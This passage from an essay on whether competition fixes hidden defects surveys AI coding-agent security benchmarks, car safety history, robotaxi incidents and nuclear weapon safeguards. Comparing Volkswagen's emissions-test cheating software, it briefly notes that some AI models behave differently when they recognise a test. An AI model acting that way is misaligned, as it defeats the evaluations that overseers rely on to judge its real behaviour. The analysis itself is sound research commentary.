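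*BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025), an early benchmark of this kind, tested how well models write the server side of web applications. The best model produced working code 62% of the time, and on average the researchers could break into around half of each model's working programs. Such results are upper limits on security, because a program may have holes that nobody tried to exploit. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) later used a language model to write attacks for the same tasks. These matched or outdid the original experts' attacks, which lowered the limit.

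*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real projects in which a human programmer had once left a security hole. In one task, an agent wrote a password-checking function that worked, but in some cases it returned measurably faster for real usernames than for invented ones, so an attacker could work out who had an account. The agent that most often wrote working code did so on 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of the tasks.

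The security company Endor Labs has since run newer agents on SusVibes tasks, and *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced LSCBench, a larger set of 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The table gives both scores for a selection of agents. Its last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of working programs that failed the security tests.

| Benchmark and date | Model (and agent software) | Works | Works and is secure | Working code that is insecure |
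|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet (SWE-agent) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| SusVibes, summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| SusVibes, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| SusVibes, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
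| LSCBench, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | Kimi-K3 (Claude Code) | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

The April figures come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the later SusVibes figures come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). Endor Labs sells tools for finding security holes, so it gains from alarming results, though it is also reporting rapid improvement. It leaves out a few unfairly strict tasks and does not count solutions that an agent remembered or looked up. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the second adjustment cuts the secure score of another model, Claude Opus 5, from 46.4% to 32.4%. Endor Labs has also refined its checks for cheating, so small differences between its runs mean little.

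Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. For the three OpenAI models in Codex, the insecure share of working code rose from 64% to 70%, then fell to 58%. But the share of all tasks that ended in working but insecure code rose from 40% to 48%, because the agents completed more tasks. A company that accepts any working code would now accept more insecure programs than before, even though each working program is somewhat less likely to be insecure.

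*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven developers on short tasks and measured the gap between the share of answers that worked and the share that were both working and secure. Every developer had narrowed this gap on at least one measure by its third generation of models, but none had closed it. Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's share of working answers rose from 69% to 94% over three generations, but its share of working and secure answers rose by about as much, so the gap hardly changed. OpenAI narrowed its gap by about 20 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but made no further progress with GPT-5.6 Sol.

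New versions also introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. GPT-4o's working programs never failed the tests for one kind of memory error, but those of OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Nearly all models in every family wrote programs that let attackers forge log entries. Results from another security company are less hopeful. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate of more than 100 models at 56%, unchanged over four years. But such an average includes many weak models, so it can stay flat while the best ones improve.

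On LSCBench, the agents produced working and secure code in 34% of attempts at tasks about memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but in under 1% of attempts at tasks where the program had to withhold private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well. A careful programmer checks the length of a list anyway, but deciding who may see a piece of data requires thinking about how people will use and attack the program.

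Kimi-K3, for example, rebuilt a service that imports settings from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which used a malicious file. It found and fixed a problem with corrupt files and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the service worked. But it failed all four security tests, because a malicious upload could make the server create files or contact an outside machine.

The agents' code was insecure partly because the prompts didn't ask for security. Wu and colleagues repeated the tasks with one added sentence telling the agent to make its code secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its score for working code fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained more than 15 points, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one. The better agents could evidently write much more secure code than they did when told only what the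 program should do. Even with the reminder, most of their programs failed to be both working and secure, and there was little improvement on the tasks about withholding information.

*SecureVibe* (2026) describes another remedy, which is training agents to plan and test for security requirements that the user has not stated. This increased the share of code that was both working and secure, without making the agents worse at ordinary programming. On some other tasks, the gap between working code and code that is also secure is already small. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code on 94.2% of 48 tasks and working, secure code on 86.7%. SusVibes and LSCBench use only tasks in which somebody once made a serious mistake, so their failure rates do not measure how much ordinary AI-written code is insecure.

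These results are evidence against the strongest version of the economic argument, that competition leaves hidden defects unfixed. GPT-6 Astra gained about 14 points over its predecessor on both scores, even though customers mainly notice the first. The most likely explanation is that competition to produce working code made the agents better programmers in general, which also made their code somewhat more secure. That would also explain why there has been so little progress on the security flaws that good programming alone does not fix.

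Buyers still have trouble rewarding a more secure agent. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), a comment on Endor Labs' September tests, estimated that Claude Fable 5.1 produced each secure solution for about $10, but that the same run created roughly $7,800 of work for human reviewers. Reviewers had to read every solution to find the secure ones. Public benchmarks could do for agents what disclosure did for older software, if customers begin to choose agents by their security scores.

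### The EU steps in

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, opens by describing two problems with connected products that legislators thought the market had not fixed. The first is that vulnerabilities are widespread and security updates are inconsistent. The second is that users lack the information to choose secure products, which resembles Akerlof's account of used cars, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

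The Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, including cameras like those Mirai hijacked. Makers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable holes, and must supply security updates for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers therefore have a reason to fix even holes that their customers would never notice and that would harm only strangers.

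The duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a security flaw in their product. The main requirements, on design and updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Until then, companies in most of the EU can legally sell a camera with the kind of password that Mirai guessed, unless other rules cover the product, such as the EU's rules for internet-connected radio equipment, which have applied since August 2025.

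## Which dangers in cars did competition remove?

A car buyer decides how safe a car to buy, but the decision also affects other people. A stronger cabin protects the people inside. Extra weight also protects them but makes a crash more dangerous for people in the other car, and a tall bonnet mostly endangers pedestrians. If competition fixes only what buyers care about, cars should have become safer for their occupants much faster than for anyone else.

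Like security holes in software, most dangerous defects in cars are reliability failures, so they are mainly useful for testing the reasoning about who bears the losses and when. Volkswagen's emissions software comes closest to a goal-stability failure, because it kept pollution within legal limits only during tests.

### Safety before and after the 1966 law

In September 1955 Ford tried to win customers from General Motors (GM) by advertising safety. Its 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way in a crash, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, reports that rivals reacted quickly. GM had decided not to offer belts, but by late autumn it was offering them as an option. Ford's suppliers, used to making about 50 buckles a month, received orders for 1,000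 a day.

Ford dropped its safety theme early in 1956, when GM's Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Ronan disagrees. Ford's market share rose slightly that year, from 27.6% to 28.4%, while industry sales fell by about a quarter. About 45% of Ford's buyers ordered the padding, and between 11% and 14% ordered belts, depending on the count. These figures suggest that safety did not drive buyers away, but they are weak evidence that it attracted many, since at least six in seven did not order belts.

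Even buyers who wanted seat belts had trouble choosing good ones. In 1956 Consumers Union tested 39 brands and found that 26 fell below minimum standards, including belts that Chevrolet and Packard offered with their cars. Nobody could have identified the substandard belts in a shop, which is the same problem Akerlof later described with used cars.

GM also had a reason to want Ford to stop, because talk of crashes might put people off cars in general. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later wrote that GM executives had lobbied their former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign. If he was right, coordination between the firms weakened safety, much as Tsoy's model of AI suppliers would predict.

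Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in 1965. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and the resulting scandal helped Congress pass a safety law in September 1966. The first federal standards took effect in 1968. By then most new American cars already had front lap belts, partly because some states had started to require them. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That estimate probably includes some lives that belts and other equipment would have saved without the law. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the early standards had not reduced total deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and hit more pedestrians. Later research has mostly found that this effect is smaller than he claimed.

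The standards gave carmakers a minimum to meet but little reason to exceed it. An official who helped start the government's crash ratings in 1979 had assumed that makers tested their cars at 4 or 5 mph above the speed the standard required, to be safe. In an account published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, the official recalls being shocked to learn that they did not. The government then began crashing cars at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the standard required, and publishing the results.

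The crash-test scores reflected real dangers. Kahane (1994) compared them with deaths in 396 head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts, and found that the driver of the car with the better score was typically 20 to 25% less likely to die. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019), publishing the results finally made manufacturers compete on safety, but so many cars now earn high scores that the program has stalled. Some injury researchers say manufacturers have tuned belts and airbags to one severe crash, which helps little in the milder crashes that cause most serious injuries.

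### Makers strengthen the side that gets tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has rated cars since 1995. In its original test, 40% of a car's front end hits a barrier at 40 mph. By 2012 almost every model earned the top rating, "good", yet drivers of those models were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only a front corner, as when a car clips a tree. Such crashes largely miss the main beams designed to absorb impact.

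In August 2012 the institute introduced a small-overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at the same speed. Nobody had been rating this kind of crash, and high prices had evidently not ensured protection against it. Claims Journal (2012) reported that of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, including the Mercedes C-Class and the Audi A4.

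Buyers seem to have noticed the test results. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, found that sales of the Volvo S60, one of the two cars rated good, were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before, but the week before was slow. Among dealers who gave figures for all four weeks of the survey, S60 sales rose by only 16% between the first week and the last, from 317 to 369. Those dealers' total Volvo sales fell over the same period, so the S60 still did comparatively well.

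By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. To find out whether passengers were as well protected as drivers, IIHS engineers ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs) that all had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one would have earned a good rating for the passenger side, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

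The 2015 Toyota RAV4 was the one rated poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers from these two cars, they could see that the structures on the two sides were different. The Subaru Forester looked symmetrical but still did much worse on the passenger's side. Subaru had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side, which a buyer could not have discovered even by taking the car apart.

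Makers may have had legitimate reasons to favour the driver's side. Every car has a driver but many have no front passenger, and IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But a spot check with the older 40% test suggests that testing mattered more than the number of passengers. In that test, the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V did about as well on the passenger's side as on the driver's side. Makers sell many of the same designs in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side. No other organisation was running the small-overlap test, so no one was using it to check both sides.

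IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its top award. Of the first 13 midsize cars it rated, 10 were good, and none had the serious structural weaknesses of the worst SUVs. IIHS's *On the right side* (2017) suggests that some companies had heeded the previous year's warning, though the two groups contained different types of car. Other companies had not, and when IIHS tested small SUVs again in 2018, it rated the Ford Escape poor. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) notes that Ford had reinforced the driver's side for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side.

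Manufacturers similarly put better belts and airbags in the front seats, where the test dummies sat, and fewer in the back. Among cars from 2007 onwards, belted people in the back are 46% more likely to die in a frontal crash than those in front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). This is because the front became safer, not because the back became more dangerous.

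| Occupant and test | Rated from | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, small overlap | 2012 | About 10% good and 40% poor | Virtually all good by 2023 |
| Front passenger, small overlap | 2017 | 1 of 7 good in the 2016 trial, 10 of 13 in the first ratings | Virtually all good by 2023 |
| Rear passenger, 40% overlap | 2022 | 2 of 15 good and 9 poor | About 60% of 2025 models tested good or acceptable |

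The later small-overlap results come from IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), which also found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The 2025 figure for back seats comes from FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners*.

The people in the passenger and back seats are often the buyer's partner and children, so b, the share of harm that falls on buyers in the private-return formula, was high. But d, the chance that buyers notice, was low. Makers already knew how to protect the passenger, since they had just done it for the driver, but they acted only after a published score let customers compare them. Neither competition nor ratings would have achieved much here without the other.

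Ratings don't always get dangers fixed, though. The Jeep Wrangler tipped onto its side in the small-overlap test in 2020 but remained popular, and Jeep did not fix the problem until the 2026 model. Minivans are family cars, yet none met the conditions for an IIHS (2026) award, which now include a good result for the back seat.

### Harm to people outside the car

Weight is the simplest example of a feature that protects a car's occupants but endangers other people. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier increases the risk of death in the struck vehicle by 40 to 50%, holding the struck vehicle's own weight constant. The study used police records of 4.8 million collisions in eight states, about 0.19% of which were fatal. A 40 to 50% increase from that average would bring the risk to between 0.27% and 0.29%. The increase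 is small in any one collision, but across the country it adds up to an annual cost of $136 billion, equivalent to a tax of $0.97 per gallon of petrol.

In a summary for Access Magazine, the two economists add that the safety a driver gains from a heavier car is worth roughly as much as the harm the added weight does to others. So extra weight mostly moves danger from one car to another. Each buyer still has a reason to choose a heavier car, and that reason gets stronger as other people's cars get heavier. By 2008 the average American car weighed about 530 pounds more than it had 20 years earlier, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*.

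The economist Michelle White's 2004 paper, *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, compared cars with light trucks, a category that includes SUVs and pickups. White estimated that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve other people. Light trucks also differ from cars in height and stiffness, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing.

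Carmakers did reduce one of these dangers without a law. The front beams of many SUVs used to sit so high that they rode over a car's bumper and crushed the cabin. In 2003 the main manufacturers agreed to build them lower, or to add a second beam, by 2009. Samuel Monfort and Joseph Nolan of IIHS later found that late-model SUVs were 132% more likely than cars to kill the driver of a car they hit in 1989–92, but only 28% more likely in 2013–16. Pickups remained about two and a half times as deadly as cars. Better side airbags in the struck cars explain part of the change. The manufacturers also acted together instead of competing, with insurers and regulators watching, so that none had to bear a cost its rivals avoided.

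Pedestrians have had less protection. In 2023 IIHS researchers studied nearly 18,000 crashes and found that pickups, SUVs and vans with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian they hit than cars with low, sloping fronts. Using different data, the economist Justin Tyndall estimated in 2024 that each extra 10 cm of front-end height raises a pedestrian's risk of death by 22%. Buyers may like a tall bonnet for its looks or the high seating position that usually comes with it, and the danger to pedestrians does buyers little harm.

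American pedestrian deaths rose 78% between 2009 and 2023, from 4,109 to 7,314, while other traffic deaths rose about 13%. Pedestrian deaths peaked in 2022, and early estimates show about 7,150 in 2024 and a further fall in the first half of 2025. The long-term rise fits the prediction that competition neglects outsiders, but vehicle design is only part of the explanation. Tyndall estimated that limiting the height of front ends to 1.25 metres would save 509 pedestrians a year, or about 7% of those killed. Fast roads, poor lighting and distracted drivers probably matter more.

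Europe has required cars to pass pedestrian-impact tests since 2005, but the US regulator did not propose a comparable standard until 2024. IIHS began rating occupant protection in 1995 but did not rate systems that brake for pedestrians until 2019. These systems reduce crashes with pedestrians by about a quarter, according to IIHS (2025), and a car now needs a good score for them to win the institute's highest award. Buyers who want the safest car for their families look for the award, so competition for these buyers gives makers a reason to protect people outside the car. That incentive depends on someone adding pedestrians to the score, and the score covers braking but not the shape of the car's front.

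### Defects that stayed hidden

GM decided against replacing a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the key out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers had encountered the weak switch by 2001, and owners complained about stalling soon after the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. According to company documents that later reached Congress, a better part would have cost about 90 cents per car in 2005 and saved 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims, so GM itself would have recovered only a small part of the cost.

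Customers therefore noticed the defect quickly, but neither they nor many people at GM knew how dangerous it was. Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by GM to investigate, reported in 2014 that its engineers had treated stalling as a customer convenience issue because they did not realise it would switch off the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which hid the difference between older and newer cars. An expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in 2010, discovered the change by comparing two switches. GM began a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

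The airbag maker Takata inflated its airbags with ammonium nitrate, which can break down over years of heat and humidity until it explodes too violently and sprays metal at the car's occupants. Competition made this worse. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that in the late 1990s GM had asked another supplier, Autoliv, to match Takata's cheaper design. Autoliv's scientists judged the chemical too dangerous, and the company lost business to Takata. Carmakers could see the lower price immediately, but a typical driver didn't know who had made the airbag.

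A Takata airbag ruptured in Alabama in 2004, and the first known American death followed in 2009. Regulators, lawsuits and press reports forced the largest recall in automotive history, covering about 67 million airbag inflators in the United States alone, where at least 28 people have died. Takata admitted in 2017 that it had given carmakers false test data, and went bankrupt that year. Bankruptcy was a heavy penalty, but it came more than 15 years after the first sales, too late to deter the original decision.

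Volkswagen hid its defect deliberately. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests using clues such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software limited the car's output of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, during a test, but on the road the car emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Proper controls would have cost Volkswagen money or made the cars less convenient to own, and the pollution mostly harmed people other than the owners, many of them years later. Volkswagen sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide and advertised them in America as "clean diesel".

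The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, helped expose the software by paying engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road. Two Volkswagens polluted far above the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it confessed in September 2015. The fraud has cost the company more than €30 billion.

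Volkswagen's software did exactly what its maker intended and misled only customers and regulators, and makers have little reason to fix behaviour they want. The software does resemble a goal-stability failure, since some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, but the case is better evidence about testing. A car that passes every known test can still behave differently elsewhere, and the engineers caught this one by measuring it in conditions the software was not designed to detect.

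Competition can also corrupt the people who test cars. Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions inspected, and private garages do this for a fee set by the state. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, analysed 28 million inspections at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The garages gave customers the pass they wanted, while other people breathed the fumes. Leniency may have mattered more there than in other markets, because garages couldn't compete by cutting prices. The result is still a reason to be wary of letting any company choose and pay its own inspector.

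### Automated driving

A robotaxi company faces different incentives from a carmaker because it operates the cars itself. It pays for the damage they cause and cannot blame a human driver. It also needs permission to use the roads, and Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, lost that permission in 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

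The software error was a reliability failure, and Cruise made it worse by not telling regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars the following month. It later paid a criminal fine for submitting a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and by 2026 Cruise no longer existed as a separate company. The victim was not a Cruise customer, and regulators, rather than disappointed passengers, forced the cars off the road.

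Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot must stay alert and take over when necessary. In April 2019 a Florida driver using it bent down to look for a dropped phone. The Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeal court to cancel or reduce the award, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

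Tesla has since settled several other cases before trial, including one over a pedestrian's death, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Buyers have had less success. An appeal court undid a class action that accused Tesla of misleading customers about what its cars could do, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. The regulator prompted the clearest change to the product. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to make Autopilot check more strictly that drivers were paying attention.

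Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, is the best counterexample to the idea that companies neglect outsiders. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that, across 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same cities. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also found large reductions in injury claims. Waymo has an interest in these results, but it publishes the underlying crash data. Competition probably doesn't explain the reductions, because Waymo had few rivals on American roads in those years. Waymo had other strong reasons to avoid hitting people, since it pays for every crash and had seen Cruise lose its permits.

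Waymo has had more trouble with school buses. Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on. This endangered children crossing the road, while a passenger might hardly notice or might welcome the quicker journey. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Georgia, and Waymo updated its software by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator about five more incidents that month, which the district said came after the update. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

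More incidents followed in January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. None of the Austin incidents had involved a collision, and Waymo maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In March, investigators reported that one of the illegal passes had resulted from a mistake by a remote worker assisting the car, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). A software update alone would not have prevented that pass. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

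## Do militaries fix the same failures that markets do?

A faulty weapon can lose an army a battle and get the soldiers who relied on it killed, which is far worse than a lost sale. The enemy also looks for faults it can use to make the weapon fail. Toyota doesn't try to make Ford's cars crash, so war ought to expose unreliable weapons faster than a market exposes unreliable products.

War also tests weapons much less often than markets test products. The United States developed precision-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and advanced sensors in the 1970s and 1980s, but *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* says they were not proven effective until the Gulf War of 1991. Until a war comes, commanders have only exercises and trials, which can miss a lot. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads, partly to save money.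 The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, and its exploders often went off early or not at all. Officials at first blamed the submarine crews, and the Navy did not have a dependable torpedo until late 1943, nearly two years after the United States entered the war.

An army both buys and uses its weapons, so its own soldiers count as buyers in the private-return formula. Civilians, allies and neighbouring countries count as outsiders.

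### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested drones against jamming, the use of radio noise to drown out a drone's control or navigation signals. One Ukrainian unit first faced serious jamming in January 2023, after moving to Huliaipole in the south-east. Within two weeks it had lost the use of three small Mavic drones, and a larger one had crashed, according to Euromaidan Press. Later the unit often lost drones on their first flight.

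American drones performed badly in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that the drones were fragile and could not cope with jamming, and that some failed to take off, finish a mission or return (summarised in Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine*, 2024). The manufacturer Skydio had designed its drone in 2019 to the US military's communication standards, so the drone met its main customer's requirements but still failed in combat. Ukraine bought tens of thousands of drones from China instead. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) heard the same complaints about American drones from every front-line drone unit visited that summer.

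Ukrainian forces dropped other weapons quickly too. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of satellite-guided Excalibur shells were hitting their targets by the time Ukraine stopped firing them in 2023. The US Army declined to buy more Switchblade 300 attack drones in April 2023, according to DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025). Their maker, AeroVironment, has since used what it learned about jamming in newer models, though DroneXL notes that it did so years after Ukraine identified the problem. Ukrainian special forces still use Switchblades against valuable stationary targets.

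Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to electronic warfare, and makers that wanted to keep selling had to adapt. Skydio redesigned its drone with another company, Armada, according to Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster. Shield AI's V-BAT withstood seven jammers at full power during two days of tests near Kyiv, then flew more than 60 miles into Russian-held territory and found a missile launcher. DroneXL's *US AI-Powered Drones Prove Their Worth in Ukraine* (2024) reports that Ukraine then asked for hundreds of V-BATs.

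Each fix prompts the enemy to look for another weakness. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so radio jamming cannot affect them. More recently Russia has fitted jammers to some of its long-range Shahed drones to disrupt Ukraine's small interceptor drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. An American analyst quoted there thought the early results were mixed.

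All these faults were reliability failures that the user noticed the same day, the kind that competition should fix best if the claim is right. They are weak evidence about goals, because human pilots were steering most of the drones. That is changing, partly because a drone that can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot is harder to jam. But once contact is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack.

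### Bombs that must always work and never go off by accident

American nuclear weapons designers called their central difficulty the always/never problem. A weapon had to explode whenever the president ordered it to, and never at any other time. Military rivalry gave commanders a reason to insist on "always", since the Soviet Union could take advantage of weapons that didn't work. But an accidental explosion was unlikely on any particular day, and most of its victims would have been civilians.

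If a bomb explodes in a plane crash, that is a reliability failure. In unauthorised use, the bomb works properly, but for someone whose aim is not the government's. This is probably the closest parallel in older weapons to a goal-stability failure, although the wrong aim belongs to a person rather than the weapon.

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase in West Germany with members of Congress. One young American soldier was guarding German fighter-bombers that carried American nuclear bombs. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs, according to Burr (2014), who edited a collection of documents on the subject.

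Coded locks were the better answer, but the military was reluctant to adopt them, as Eric Schlosser describes in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and considered readiness more important. Sandia, the laboratory that developed the locks, changed their name from Prescribed to Permissive Action Links, hoping officers would object to them less. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allies until there was a plan to install locks, and the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

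The United States took longer to put locks on nuclear weapons based at home than on those based abroad. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Burr that Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977.

Protection against accidents also came slowly. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, reports that one bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell, and that only a switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion. Crashes of two more bombers carrying nuclear weapons scattered plutonium in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

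By 1972 Sandia's engineers had worked out how to make a bomb much safer in a crash or fire. The bomb would arm only if it received an electrical signal unlike any that an accident could produce. Barriers would keep stray current away from the detonators, and some essential parts would fail in a fire before the barriers did, leaving the bomb unable to explode.

Sandia began putting the new design into bombs in 1976, but thousands of older bombs remained in service. Its vice president Glenn Fowler had recommended in a 1974 letter that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon carried by aircraft. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history obtained by the National Security Archive, describes the response as "mostly delaying actions". In a briefing, Sandia's staff showed officials circuit boards burned in tests that simulated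 accidents. Many officers thought the weapons were already safe enough, and some officials took the briefing as an attack on how they managed the stockpile. In 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

The delay ended in 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who had pressed for the changes since 1973, briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, and Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. *The Washington Post* published the story the following spring. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then took the missiles of greatest concern off the bombers kept ready for immediate take-off, and by the end of the year he had made their removal permanent in peacetime. The Cold War was ending, which made the missiles easier to give up, so this improvement came as military competition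 was weakening.

The military could reject even an agreed safety measure for the sake of performance. In the 1980s experts wanted the Navy's new W-88 warhead to contain an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. The Navy refused because the explosive was heavier, so each missile would have had to carry fewer warheads or fly a shorter distance.

This history fits the economic reasoning better than the claim about goals. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe less than two years after Agnew's visit, while protecting older bombs from accidents took far longer. A president who might lose control of American weapons had a personal stake in the locks and the authority to order them. Independent safety reviewers could sometimes force changes too. Stevens recounts that one review found that a submarine crew member could launch a Polaris missile by tampering with its circuits,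 and that the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes it had first tried to limit.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined whether careful organisations can run dangerous technology without serious accidents. Optimists pointed to backups, training and learning from mistakes. Pessimists replied that in a complicated system, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. Sagan found many near misses that supported the pessimists. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots were starting to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that officials often hid such incidents or blamed junior staff, which prevented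 others from learning from them.

### Patriot in 2003

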